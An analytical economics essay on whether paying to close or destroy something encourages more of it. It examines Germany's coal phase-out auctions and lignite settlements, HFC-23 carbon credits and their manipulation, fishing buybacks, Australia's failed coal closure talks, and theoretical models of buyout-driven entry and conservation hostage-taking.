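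These cases show that a closure scheme can pay the owners of new plants a lot of money without having caused anyone to build them. Whether the prospect of payment contributed to the building depends on what the companies expected years earlier, when they decided to build.

### Could investors have expected the money?

The companies that built Westfalen E and Moorburg could not have expected these auctions. They had committed to building the plants years before opening them, and both plants were already running when the cabinet appointed the Coal Commission in 2018. The plants were part of a wave of construction that added about 7 GW of hard coal capacity after 2010.

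If an investor had nevertheless assumed a one-in-five chance of a payment at the highest cap, that would have added €33,000 per MW to the plant's expected value, or about 2% of the cost of building it. The payment would have been worth less than that to the investor when deciding whether to build, because it would have arrived many years later.

A more general expectation of compensation may have mattered more. Investors knew that the constitution protected their property, and they may have assumed that the state would fully compensate them if it ever closed their plants. If so, they probably built some plants that would otherwise have looked too risky. The auction results are weak evidence of whether German investors thought this way in the 2000s, because owners bid after carbon prices had risen and coal had lost much of its political support. The payments would have badly disappointed an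 investor who had counted on recovering the cost of building a plant.

### The ban on new plants and the exception for Datteln 4

In January 2019, the Coal Commission recommended that no new coal plants open, so a company planning one after that had to expect that the plant would never be allowed to run. Section 53 of the law that the Bundestag later passed forbids building or commissioning new coal plants.

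The exception was Datteln 4, a plant in western Germany owned by the energy company Uniper. It started commercial operation in 2020, the only coal plant to do so after the Coal Commission finished its work. One expert who advised the Bundestag on the bill thought this departure from the Commission's recommendations was unjustified.

The agency calculated how much capacity to buy in the later rounds by comparing the capacity still operating with the legal target. To make up for the exception for Datteln 4, the law added 1 GW to the result. Scott and colleagues note that round 4 took place only because of this addition. The largest winner in that round was Uniper itself, which closed the 510 MW unit Staudinger 5. Given the range of winning bids, Uniper received between €38 million and €59 million.

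Uniper opened a new coal plant, Datteln 4, and was then paid to close an older one in a round that would not have happened without the new plant. This is the closest the German scheme came to paying a company for adding capacity. Uniper is very unlikely to have opened Datteln 4 to get this payment, since a gigawatt of coal capacity costs about €1.5 billion at the benchmark and Uniper could not have known that it would win. But a scheme that pays for each closure without limiting an owner's total capacity can end up paying owners to replace old plants with new ones. In Germany, the ban prevented any other company from doing the same.

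### Would a new plant have lost the auction?

In *The economics of coal phaseouts*, Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024) address the concern that companies might build plants in order to be paid to close them. They argue that a new plant would need a higher payment than existing plants and so would be more likely to lose the auction. They add that new coal plants are unprofitable in most places and illegal in some, including Germany. Zaehringer also co-wrote Frontier Economics' criticism of the German auction's design.

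Their point about losing the auction holds for a company deciding whether to build, which has to recover the building cost. It is less convincing once the plant exists, because that money is spent whatever the owner does. Only the profit lost by closing then matters, so a new plant with poor prospects can bid very low. In round 1, for example, three of the newest units in the country won, and Moorburg's owner asked for less than it could have got. The carbon adjustment also helped these units.

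The argument doesn't work in rounds that attract too few bids either. In rounds 3, 5, 6 and 7, the agency accepted every valid bid, so a new plant could have bid up to the cap without losing to a cheaper one. The highest cap of the four was €155,000 per MW, in round 3, which is about a tenth of the €1.5 million per MW that building a plant would have cost. By the investment rule, if closure was certain, the plant would have had to earn the other €1.345 million per MW from selling electricity before it closed. Vattenfall accepted at most €57,000 per MW to give up all the future profits of a five-year-old plant, which suggests that a new plant could not have earned that much.

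Srivastav and Zaehringer are therefore right that the auctions were unlikely to attract new plants, but the ban and the cap mattered more than competition between bidders. Time also mattered, because the last round came only three years after the law passed and coal plants usually take longer than that to plan and build.

A high enough cap would have removed one of these protections. Without a cap, the owner of the Zolling unit, the only eligible bidder in round 6, could have asked for almost any price. Frontier Economics later complained, with good reason, that the caps were too low because electricity prices had risen sharply since parliament set them. A cap that rises with the profits of existing plants brings in more sellers, but it also makes an additional plant slightly more attractive to build. Germany could have raised its caps a lot before this became a problem, since the highest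 cap would have had to rise about ninefold to cover the full cost of building a plant.

German companies did not build coal plants to collect closure payments, but the law forbade it and they would have lost most of their money. Their behavior is therefore only weak evidence of how firms behave in general.

### Keeping old plants open

Delaying a closure was far cheaper than building a plant. Scott and colleagues estimate that a coal plant's fixed operating and maintenance costs are €30,000–€50,000 per MW a year. They presume that some old plants were losing money between 2018 and 2020, and a few owners may have kept them running in the hope of winning an auction.

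Suppose a hypothetical plant had fixed costs of €40,000 per MW a year and earned enough from selling electricity to cover half of them. Keeping it open from the Coal Commission's report in January 2019 until the first awards in December 2020 would have lost its owner a little under €40,000 per MW. The average winner in round 1 received €66,259 per MW. If the plant had covered none of its fixed costs, the loss would have been nearly €80,000 per MW, and the owner would have needed an unusually high winning bid to come out ahead. Waiting was therefore a reasonable bet for owners whose plants were losing money slowly, provided they thought they had a good chance of winning.

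Scott and colleagues do not identify any plant whose owner did this, and they describe it as a high-risk strategy that was probably not the normal way to run a power plant. But the strategy fits the prices well, because the payment could far exceed the cost of waiting but never came close to the cost of building.

### Closures that were coming anyway

Winners in round 1 had to stop offering coal power on the market one month after the award. Srivastav and Zaehringer worry that this short deadline favoured owners who had already planned to close. A company that still had workers to redeploy, or customers who depended on heat from the plant, would have found it hard to take part.

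Some owners in rounds 2, 3 and 5 bid zero, so their closures cost the government nothing. These bids suggest that at least a few owners were ready to leave coal without payment. Because the government paid each winner the amount it had bid, other owners in the same position had good reason to ask for more. An owner who would have closed for €10,000 per MW but guessed that €50,000 would still win could bid €50,000 and keep the extra €40,000.

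Owners also had reasons to close or convert coal plants apart from the auctions. Those whose plants produced both heat and power could get a separate government bonus for replacing them with gas or other alternatives, and many probably found this safer than bidding. Round 3 fell about 350 MW short, but the Bundesnetzagentur still expected to meet the 2022 target, partly because owners were closing or converting plants outside the auctions. After round 6, the agency ordered the carmaker Volkswagen to stop burning coal at its Heizkraftwerk West plant, but Volkswagen intended to shut it earlier anyway, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany continues coal exit auctions amid energy crisis*.

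Owners have continued to leave the coal market since the auctions ended. By September 2025, hard coal capacity had fallen 854 MW below the level the law requires for 2028, according to Energy Chronicle's *No coal-fired power ban necessary for 2028 either* (2025). So the agency did not have to order any closures for 2028, and it had not needed to for 2027 either.

One likely reason is the rising price of carbon. European power companies must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The price of a permit rose from about €15 when the Coal Commission first met to about €30 at the first auction and above €80 by early 2022. Higher permit prices would probably have closed some of the auctioned plants within a few years, so the government paid those plants to close earlier than they otherwise would have.

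The auctions may still have been good value. Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen estimate that replacing the coal power with Germany's usual mix of electricity would avoid about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which works out at a little over €2 per tonne. If the auctions caused only a tenth of that reduction, the cost would be about €23 per tonne, still below the permit price at the time of the first auction. Even that smaller reduction depends on the government cancelling the permits that the closed plants no longer need, as it has committed to do. Otherwise, other companies can buy those permits and emit more.

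### Waiting for a better round

Owners also had to choose when to sell. Scott and colleagues think that the winners of round 2, who received at most €59,000 per MW, bid low because they did not expect a third round. The third round took place almost four months later, and the government wanted to buy nearly 2,500 MW, much more than the industry expected. Too few owners took part, so every bidder was paid, and owners who had waited did better than those who sold in round 2, receiving an average of almost €103,000 per MW.

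The law included several measures to discourage waiting. The cap fell over time, owners of old plants risked being ordered to give up coal without payment from round 5 on, and payments stopped after round 7. Between rounds 3 and 4, the cap dropped by €39,000 per MW, while the date for giving up coal became about seven months later. For an owner who could have sold at the cap in round 3, waiting made sense only if those extra months would earn more than €39,000 per MW. Few coal plants would have earned that much in an ordinary year.

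But in 2022, gas became scarce after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, French nuclear plants were out of action, and electricity prices rose sharply. Owners now had much more profit to lose by closing their coal plants, but the caps stayed the same. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* (2023) gives this as the probable reason owners stayed away from the later rounds. Closures can have a similar effect, because each one makes electricity a little scarcer and so raises the remaining plants' profits.

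The threat of being ordered to close without payment did not attract enough bids to fill the rounds either. These orders applied to the oldest plants, so owners of newer ones could skip the auctions with little risk. The agency ordered three plants, with a combined capacity of 1.4 GW, to stop burning coal. The largest was the energy company EnBW's Heilbronn 7, with a capacity of nearly 780 MW (Bundesnetzagentur, *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process*, 2023). A plant of that size would have earned about €69 million at the price cap for round 7, but EnBW received 30 months' notice and no payment for the closure.

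The government also had to reverse some of the closures it had paid for. To protect the electricity supply, it passed a law that let plants due to close in 2022 and 2023 return to the market for as long as the gas emergency lasted, until spring 2024 at the latest. By 9 January 2023, the owners of 12 units had announced a return. These units totalled 4,166 MW, or 40% of the capacity that the auctions had bought by then. They could return because they were still standing and able to burn coal. A payer that wants a permanent closure has to pay for the equipment to be dismantled, or accept that a future government may want to use it again.

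### The lignite settlements

Most of the money for closures went to lignite plants. RWE and LEAG (the main lignite company in eastern Germany) dominated the sector, so the Coal Commission thought competitive auctions could not work. Many lignite plants also stand beside the mines that supply them, which makes it hard to price a plant on its own. The government negotiated instead and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.

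Green Planet Energy's *Kosten für die Stilllegung von Kohlekraftwerken im Jahr 2021* (2023), a calculation by an energy cooperative, divides this €4.35 billion by 17,185 MW and gets about €253,000 per MW, roughly three and a half to four times what the auctions cost. The comparison is a little unfair because the lignite money also covers mine restoration and support for workers, but the difference fits Srivastav and Zaehringer's warning about negotiated payments. An owner knows much better than the government what its plant will earn, and without competitors it loses nothing by exaggerating those earnings.

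The government published no formula for the payments, and in March 2021 the European Commission opened an investigation because it doubted that they were proportionate. It later approved both payments. Wettengel (2025) reports in *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures* that the Commission found in November 2025 that the money for LEAG was limited to the minimum necessary. LEAG will receive the money in instalments and close its plants in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038. Whether the last plants would still have been profitable by then depends heavily on the price of carbon, so it is hard to know how much profit LEAG is giving up.

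Even the negotiated rate was only about a sixth of the €1.5 million benchmark for building coal capacity, so a company that already owned lignite plants would have lost heavily by building another to add to its claim, even if the law had allowed it. Such a company did have a lot to gain from predicting high future profits.

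## Where have payments to stop led to more of what was to be stopped?

The clearest example comes from the chemical industry. Firms could earn carbon credits by destroying a waste gas, HFC-23, and some made more of the gas in order to destroy it. A credit could sell for about 25 times the cost of making and destroying the gas it covered. In Germany, the highest payment for closing a coal plant was only about a ninth of the cost of building one. The evidence from government attempts to buy out fishing boats and Australian coal plants is weaker, and it concerns owners returning to the industry or delaying their exit more than owners building.

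### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the emissions of richer countries. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let those countries meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project had kept out of the air.

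HFC-23 is a waste gas that forms whenever a plant makes HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for Teflon. Every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 yields 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23. Under Kyoto accounting, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed. The plants stayed open, so these were not strictly closure payments, but the incentive was similar because a firm could earn credits only if it had gas to destroy.

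Wara (2008) calculated in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* that, with credits at €10 each, a typical plant earned €3.51 by destroying the waste from one kilogram of refrigerant and spent €0.09 doing so. The refrigerant itself sold for about €1.60. The 19 plants that joined expected to earn almost 82 million credits a year, worth about €820 million at €10 each. Destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost roughly $31 million a year. Credit prices later peaked above €24, in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

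A plant could earn more credits by making more refrigerant, which would have cost at most about €4.80 per credit even if it threw the refrigerant away. It could earn them much more cheaply by running the process less efficiently, so that more of the raw material turned into HFC-23, the waste it was paid to destroy. Each extra kilogram of HFC-23 meant roughly a kilogram less refrigerant, worth €1.60, and cost another €2.95 to destroy. The plant received 11.7 credits, worth €117, for about €0.40 each.

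The CDM's Executive Board, the United Nations body that ran the scheme, recognised the danger early and set three limits:

- A plant qualified only if it had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, which kept new plants out.
- It could claim credits only on as much refrigerant as it had made in its best year of that period.
- The waste rate that counted for credits (tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of refrigerant) could not exceed the plant's lowest yearly rate in that period, or 3% if that was lower.

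A plant whose credits were limited to 10,000 tonnes of output and a 3% waste rate could claim for up to 300 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, worth about €35 million. That would have repaid its equipment within a year, even if the initial investment was $13.6 million, the figure given in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016). Waste beyond the limits earned nothing, so the plant had no reason to exceed them. But cutting the waste rate from 3% to 1.5% would have lost it about €17 million a year in credits.

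### How the plants responded

The limits depended on how each plant had operated up to the end of 2004. Munnings and colleagues note that the HFC-23 programme became public in 2003, so managers had a year or more to raise their limits by raising output. Wara found that production at participating plants grew by 50% between 2002 and 2004, while analysts had predicted 33% growth for the industry. He thinks some firms were probably manipulating their limits, but says it is impossible to tell from the public data whether firms raised output because of the credits or because of demand for refrigerant.

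A technical panel reported a similar pattern in the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*. Fourteen of the 19 plants had their highest output in the last year that counted. Ordinary industry growth could also explain this, as could some plants' recent switch from making older refrigerants.

Better evidence comes from the years when plants were earning credits, when a few were temporarily unable to claim them. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) analyses 163 monitoring reports from the plants. One plant in China and one in Mexico reached a yearly limit on output early, so they could not claim any credits for a whole monitoring period. Both made much less waste per tonne of refrigerant during that period than when they could claim credits. One plant's rate during such a period was only 1.1%.

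Eleven other plants kept their waste rates at or just above the level that earned the most credits, although rates at many plants had varied much more before the scheme. Another Chinese plant made 15–20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, stopped in April 2008, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next credit year. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) likewise concluded that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made.

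The Board's panel confirmed the allegations about particular plants but said this was "not universal behavior". Some plants did the opposite, and for several years two made less refrigerant than they could have claimed credits for. The panel also suggested that a plant might stop after reaching its limit because that was a convenient time for annual maintenance. This is plausible for the plant that restarted on 1 May, but it doesn't explain why two plants that kept running produced so much less waste. Two plants are a small sample, but the comparison is good because each plant is compared with itself.

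Carbon Market Watch also points out that the price of the refrigerant in China fell from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, although raw materials had become more expensive. The price could have fallen because plants that made refrigerant mainly for the credits produced more than the market needed. The panel was less convinced, because demand was still well above the amount of refrigerant that qualified for credits.

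### What happened when Russian plants dropped the limits

Russia took part in Joint Implementation, a Kyoto scheme that ran parallel to the CDM, for countries with their own emission targets. Two Russian factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, an even stronger greenhouse gas. Two of the three projects at these factories used the CDM's limits at first. In June 2011 both projects removed the limits and backdated the change to January 2010, which the auditor accepted.

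Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, report that production of both waste gases at these projects jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011. The third project began claiming credits without limits, and its waste also rose well above past levels. Most of the increase came from making more waste per tonne of product, not from making more product.

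They estimate the excess at 28–33 million credits, or 66–79% of all the credits the projects received for periods without limits. At the mid-2011 price of a little over €10 per credit, the excess would have been worth about €300 million.

This is the strongest evidence that payment led firms to make more of what they were paid to destroy. The increase came at the same factories, just when extra waste started to earn money, and for two different gases. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss said the researchers could not prove fraud but could point to the timing. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre disputed the findings. Some of the reported increase may also not have happened, because the monitoring reports contained impossible figures, such as periods in which a plant destroyed more HFC-23 than it had made.

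### Did the credits still reduce emissions?

Munnings and colleagues argue that critics of the CDM counted the undeserved credits it issued but not the waste gas that plants destroyed without credit. The limits on the plants' credits stayed at the levels of the early 2000s while the industry grew, so this uncredited destruction may have been large. In the study's middle scenario, 12 plants in China and Mexico received undeserved credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 from 2006 to 2013 and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit.

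The result depends heavily on how much the plants would have emitted without the scheme, which nobody can observe. Under the other two scenarios for the scheme as it actually worked, the net effect ranges from about 118 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide to a saving of 503 million tonnes. The middle scenario assumes that each plant's emissions would have grown from their 2002 level until 2008. This allows for little reduction in waste rates, although two plants did reduce theirs when they could not earn credits.

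If the middle scenario is right, buyers got about as much reduction overall as they paid for, because cautious limits made up for the manipulation. That is consistent with the evidence that some plants made extra waste. Buyers still paid far more than the reduction cost to achieve.

### New plants and the end of the credits

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider, Calel (2011) argues that time inconsistency affected the Board too. In Calel's model, a developer builds a plant that is profitable only with credits, expecting that the Board would rather grant them than let the plant release its waste gas. Calel finds that the Board would grant the credits even if it faced the same choice many times.

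According to Wara, China argued for admitting new plants and the European Union argued against it. The Board did not admit them, and they were still ineligible when Munnings and colleagues wrote in 2016. Without credits, however, a new plant had no reason to destroy its HFC-23 and could release it instead. A payer that enforces a cut-off date therefore has to accept some harm that it could have paid to prevent.

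None of the evidence identifies a plant that a firm built to earn CDM credits later. Munnings and colleagues say the CDM did not encourage firms to build new plants, because new plants could not take part. That doesn't quite follow, since a firm might have built one in the hope that the rules would change. Wara worried that firms would deliberately build inefficient plants to qualify for more credits later.

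Excluding new plants may also have kept old ones open, because an owner who replaced an old plant with a cleaner one would have lost the credits. Carbon Market Watch and the Board's panel both raise this possibility, but neither names a plant where it happened.

Governments reduced the rewards in several ways. China, for example, taxed its plants' revenue from the credits at 65%. Wara calculated that, after the tax, making refrigerant solely to earn credits would be worthwhile only if they sold for more than €15 each. The tax did much less to discourage firms from producing extra waste, since a firm that kept €3.50 from a €10 credit still earned almost nine times what the credit cost to produce.

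The European Union, a major buyer, then banned the credits from its emissions trading system starting in 2013, with a short grace period for earlier reductions. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) gives as one reason that high returns encouraged plants to make refrigerant "at the maximum level allowed". New Zealand also banned the credits.

The Board's advisers proposed cutting the waste rate that counted for credits to 1.0% in a note published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, and a later version of the rules adopted that figure. Carbon Market Watch had wanted 0.2%. At 0.2%, the credits from a kilogram of refrigerant would have earned about €0.23. That is well below the refrigerant's price but more than the €0.09 it cost to destroy the waste, so a firm would have had good reason to destroy its waste gas but no reason to make more of it.

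Plants that could no longer sell their credits because of the bans might stop destroying the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that this could release the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

### Fishing vessel buybacks

When too many boats compete for a limited number of fish, governments sometimes buy vessels or fishing permits and retire them. Critics often say that fishing capacity gradually returns afterwards. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (2005), Clark, Munro and Sumaila went further, with a model in which vessel owners who expect a buyback invest more before it happens.

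Suppose, for example, that a fishery will yield $80 million in profit, in today's money and before the cost of boats, however many boats share it. Each boat costs $1 million. Owners will build 80 boats, because with any more the average boat would not earn back its cost. If they expect the government to buy 20 boats for $1 million each, they can expect $100 million between them, so they build 100. The government then buys 20, leaving the same 80 boats there would have been without the scheme. The $20 million it spent has all gone into building boats that weren't needed.

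An owner in this example has only a one-in-five chance of selling, so the expected payment is $200,000, a fifth of the cost of a boat. That is enough to justify the investment because fishing covers the other four-fifths.

The example applies only if owners can still add boats once they expect a buyback. If the government has already closed the fishery to new vessels, owners can only enlarge the boats they have or hold on to permits they no longer use. Keeping an unused permit costs very little, so even a small chance of a buyback could make it worthwhile.

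Actual buybacks provide better evidence about what owners do afterwards than about what they do in advance. Some fishers who sold their boats returned when conditions improved, which is one of the main reasons buybacks have failed to reduce capacity for long. Their return doesn't show that anyone built a boat in order to sell it. The prediction that owners invest more before a buyback comes mainly from theory.

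Owners who stay also have more reason to invest. Suppose 100 boats share $10 million a year in profit. If the government retires 20 and the total catch stays the same, each remaining boat's share rises from $100,000 to $125,000. Owners may then buy bigger engines or better equipment to get more of the catch. A review for the IATTC, which manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, concludes that long-run gains depend on limiting the replacement and expansion of boats and equipment. Another IATTC paper warns that buybacks can worsen overinvestment by raising profits. It still describes a continuing buyback as one of the few useful tools for international fisheries, provided governments limit both entry and each vessel's capacity.

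The prospect of public money can also displace private money. Boat owners in Norway had a preliminary plan to finance a buyback themselves, but abandoned it when they learned that the government was prepared to help. The expectation of payment didn't lead them to add boats, however.

### Australia's Contracts for Closure

In 2011, Australia's Labor government offered to pay some of the country's dirtiest coal plants to close. It hoped to retire about 2,000 megawatts (MW). The plants would close between July 2016 and June 2020, though the government would consider earlier dates, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Contract for Closure Program*.

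The Australian Government's *2012‑13 Budget* (2012) lists the five plants whose owners the government invited to negotiate. Hazelwood and Yallourn were large plants in Victoria. Energy Brix in Victoria, Playford B in South Australia and Collinsville in Queensland were much smaller.

The programme was for existing plants, and nobody could have built a new one in time to take part, but it gave owners a reason to delay closing.

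The talks missed their deadline of 30 June 2012, and the government ended them on 5 September. The energy minister, Martin Ferguson, said there was "a material gap" between what the owners wanted and what the government would pay, according to SBS's *Labor scraps plan to close dirty power stations* (2012). Business Recorder's *Australia abandons coal power plant closure plans* (2012) reports that the government would not pay more than the maximum it had set.

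The government and the owners probably disagreed about how much profit the plants would earn. Crikey, an Australian news site, predicted that the owners of Hazelwood and Yallourn would want at least a billion dollars. Australia had just introduced a carbon price, and the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, had promised to abolish it. An owner who expected Abbott to win the next election would put a much higher value on a coal plant than a government that expected its own policy to last.

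A week before the talks ended, the government had also dropped its planned minimum carbon price. Ferguson denied that this had contributed to the failure but later admitted that it was "a very minor factor", according to Environment Victoria, a campaign group. International Business Times also mentioned falling international carbon prices. Environment Victoria argued instead that linking Australia's carbon price to Europe's would probably make the plants less valuable in the long run, so the government should have used this to negotiate a lower price. It also complained that the government was paying stations like Hazelwood to keep operating. Those payments would have raised the price of a closure, because an owner who closed would have lost them.

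Four of the five plants then closed without a closure payment from the federal government. Collinsville stopped generating soon after the talks failed, and Energy Brix closed in 2014. Playford B's owner mothballed it in 2012 and closed it permanently in 2016. Hazelwood, by far the largest of the four, closed in March 2017. The four plants had a combined capacity of about 2,200 MW, slightly more than the government had wanted to buy. The fifth, Yallourn, kept running, and in 2021 its owner announced that the plant would close in 2028.

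Paying Hazelwood to close would have made little difference, because the plant closed anyway only nine months after July 2016, the earliest closure date in the government's plan. But a contract with Yallourn would have brought its closure forward by at least eight years.

But Crikey described the programme as a way to secure the electricity supply rather than to make plants close sooner. The government feared that owners under financial pressure would shut plants down suddenly, and a contract would have fixed the closure date well in advance. Hazelwood's owner gave about five months' notice, and electricity prices rose sharply afterwards. Paying for a few years' warning might have been worthwhile, but probably not at a price of a billion dollars.

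None of this shows that the hope of payment kept plants open. Collinsville and Playford B stopped operating around the time the talks failed, as one would expect if their owners had been waiting for an offer, but weak electricity demand and the plants' age could also explain the timing. Energy Brix ran for about two more years and Hazelwood for more than four, so their owners must have had other reasons to continue. A better test would compare these five plants with similar ones whose owners had no prospect of payment.

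### Payments that firms did not chase

Some credit schemes showed little sign of this behaviour. Kollmuss and colleagues examined the six largest types of project under Joint Implementation and rated only one type highly for the quality of its credits. Projects of that type destroyed nitrous oxide, a waste gas from making nitric acid, at an average cost of €0.89 or €3.18 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, depending on the method.

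Nitrous oxide is a much weaker greenhouse gas than HFC-23. France's national limit allowed 7 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. Under Kyoto accounting, this equals about 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at €10 a credit a plant at the limit could have earned about €22 per tonne of acid. That is a small part of what the acid costs to make, so nobody would have made extra acid for the credits. A plant could still have let its nitrous oxide per tonne of acid rise, but many of the countries involved regulated emissions from these plants.

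Payments can also go to firms for doing what they had already planned. Wara describes 24 gas-fired power plants in China, essentially all those built or under construction from 2005, whose developers applied for CDM credits. The developers claimed that none of the plants could go ahead without the credits. If that were true, China would have built almost no gas plants without the scheme, even though the government had planned them and had ensured that a major new pipeline would supply the gas. The credits probably caused few of these plants to be built, so the problem was a lack of additionality (paying for what would have happened anyway) rather than firms building plants in order to be paid.

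### Payment and cost per eligible unit

| Scheme | Eligible unit | Payment | Cost of one more unit | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 credits under the CDM | Tonne of CO₂ equivalent | About €10, up to the plant's limits | About €0.40 by making more waste, or up to €4.80 by making unwanted refrigerant | Some plants made more waste |
| HFC-23 credits in Russia after June 2011 | Tonne of CO₂ equivalent | Just over €10, with no limits | Probably similar to the CDM | Waste rose abruptly |
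| Nitrous oxide credits | Tonne of CO₂ equivalent | About €10 | The cost of making almost half a tonne of acid, plus destruction | Credits mostly sound |
| Fishing buybacks | Vessel or permit | Varies | Price of a vessel minus its fishing profits, or very little to keep an unused permit | Some sellers returned and remaining owners had more reason to invest |
| Australian coal talks | MW of coal capacity | None, though a billion dollars for Hazelwood would have been about A$625,000 | Losses from staying open while the talks lasted | Possible delay at two small plants |
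| German coal auctions | MW of coal capacity | At most €165,000 | About €1.5 million to build | No building for payment |

The table leaves out an important difference between the CDM and Russia. Although the average payment was similar, a CDM plant that had reached its limits earned nothing for another tonne of waste, however high the credit price was, while a Russian plant after June 2011 earned the full price.

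Firms also seem to have chosen the cheapest way to qualify. Making refrigerant just to throw it away would have returned about twice its cost at €10 a credit, and there is only indirect evidence that anyone did this. Making more waste returned about 25 times its cost, which is mainly what the Russian plants did.

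## Can a firm be paid for threatening to build?

A firm that makes extra waste gas or keeps an old plant open has to spend money before anyone pays it, but announcing a plan to build costs almost nothing. If firms were paid for announcements alone, almost any payment would make it profitable to announce another plan. This rarely happens, because the payer has to believe that the firm would go ahead and expect to lose more from the project than it would pay to prevent it.

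Suppose a factory would earn its owner $80 million and do $60 million of harm to the public. An efficient firm could build it for $70 million and make a $10 million profit. An inefficient firm would have to spend $100 million and would lose $20 million. Both announce that they will build, and each asks the government for $15 million to drop the plan.

A government that can see both firms' costs will pay only the efficient one, because the other would lose money by building. If the government knows that one of the two threats is real but not which, it pays both, since spending $30 million prevents $60 million of harm. The inefficient firm collects $15 million for giving up a factory it would never have built, and others like it will start announcing plans to build. Once there are three bluffing firms for each real one, the government spends $60 million to prevent $60 million of harm and gains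 nothing.

The government could wait to see who starts building, which would expose the bluffers but raise the price of stopping the efficient firm. Once that firm has spent its $70 million, it would give up $80 million by closing, which is more than the harm the factory does.

A firm can also make an empty threat credible by spending money. If the inefficient firm spends the first $30 million, it needs only another $70 million to finish a factory worth $80 million, so it is better off finishing. Even a government that knows the firm's costs has to take the threat seriously. The firm will accept anything above $10 million to stop, and the government will pay up to $60 million. If they settle halfway, at $35 million, the firm makes $5 million after subtracting what it spent on a factory it never wanted. The payment should therefore be compared with the cost of a convincing start, which may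 be much less than the cost of the finished asset.

### Entering a market in order to be bought

The payer can also be a company that wants to avoid competition. Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that the chance of being bought out can make it profitable for a firm to enter a market where it would otherwise lose money.

In the model, an established firm chooses how much capacity to build, and then a newcomer decides whether to enter. If the newcomer enters, the established firm can buy it or compete with it. Both firms know all the costs, so the newcomer can't bluff and must actually build.

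In a numerical version, the newcomer would have to spend $300 on capacity to earn $299 by competing, so without a buyout it stays out. If it did enter, the two firms would earn $598 between them as competitors but $1,424 as a monopoly. A buyout would therefore raise their combined earnings by $826. If they split this gain equally, the newcomer sells for $712 (the $299 it would earn by competing plus half the gain), which is more than twice what it spent on capacity.

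The established firm can't credibly announce that it never buys competitors, because once the newcomer has entered, refusing to buy would cost the established firm $413. The same time inconsistency makes governments' promises not to pay hard to believe. Building spare capacity to threaten a price war doesn't help either. Rasmusen finds that it can backfire, because a buyout is worth more when the firms would lose more by competing.

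After the purchase, the merged firm has 60 units of capacity and uses 45. The established firm's profit is $412, compared with $999 if nobody could enter. Its customers gain because it would otherwise have produced only 40 units, but if the product were harmful, the extra output would be another drawback.

The result depends on having few possible entrants. Rasmusen notes that the presence of several potential entrants, or several established firms, can discourage firms from entering a market in order to be bought out. Buying one of many competitors does little to restore a monopoly, so the buyout price will be low and no firm wants to enter first.

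### Selling restraint

A forest owner already has something that others want to protect. In *The market for conservation and other hostages*, Harstad (2016) asks why buyers so often fail to save a forest that they value more than its owner does.

The model has one owner and one buyer, and each knows what the forest is worth to the other. In each period, the buyer decides whether to buy at a price that would leave both better off. If the buyer waits, the owner decides whether to cut down the trees. The buyer benefits from the forest for as long as it stands, whoever owns it.

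This gives the buyer a reason to delay. If the owner is sure to leave the forest standing, the buyer has no need to pay. If the owner is sure to cut, the buyer will pay at once, but an owner who expects this will wait for the money instead of cutting. Neither can therefore follow a predictable plan. In the equilibrium that Harstad studies, the buyer buys with probability b, and if the buyer has not bought, the owner cuts with probability c. With no cost of guarding the forest, the formulas in Harstad's 2013 working paper of the same name become:

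b = C(1 − δ) / [δ(P − C)]

c = P(1 − δ) / (E − δP)

C is what the owner would earn by cutting, E is what the buyer would lose, P is the price, and δ is the value today of a dollar in the next period. The formulas apply when P is greater than C/δ and less than E.

Suppose cutting down the forest would earn the owner $40 million and cost the buyer $100 million, the price is $70 million, and a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today. Each year the buyer then has about a 7% chance of buying, and if it doesn't, the owner has about a 10% chance of cutting. The forest has a 58% chance of eventually being cut down, even though it is worth two and a half times as much standing as cut down.

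The owner gains little from this threat. Its expected payoff is C/δ, or about $42 million, compared with $40 million from cutting immediately. Raising the buyer's value for the forest would not increase this payoff. At the same price, the owner would become less likely to cut, but the buyer would be no more likely to pay. If the price rose too, the buyer would become less likely to pay, which would cancel the owner's gain from the higher price. An owner who hopes to be paid not to cut does, however, have good reason to make cutting more profitable. If a new logging road raised the value of cutting to $50 million, the owner's expected payoff would rise to almost $53 million. At the same price, the buyer's yearly chance of buying would also rise, to about 13%.

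Harstad's working paper gives an example from the Solomon Islands, where villagers had agreed to protect dolphins for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. They received little of the money and killed as many as 900 dolphins in retaliation.

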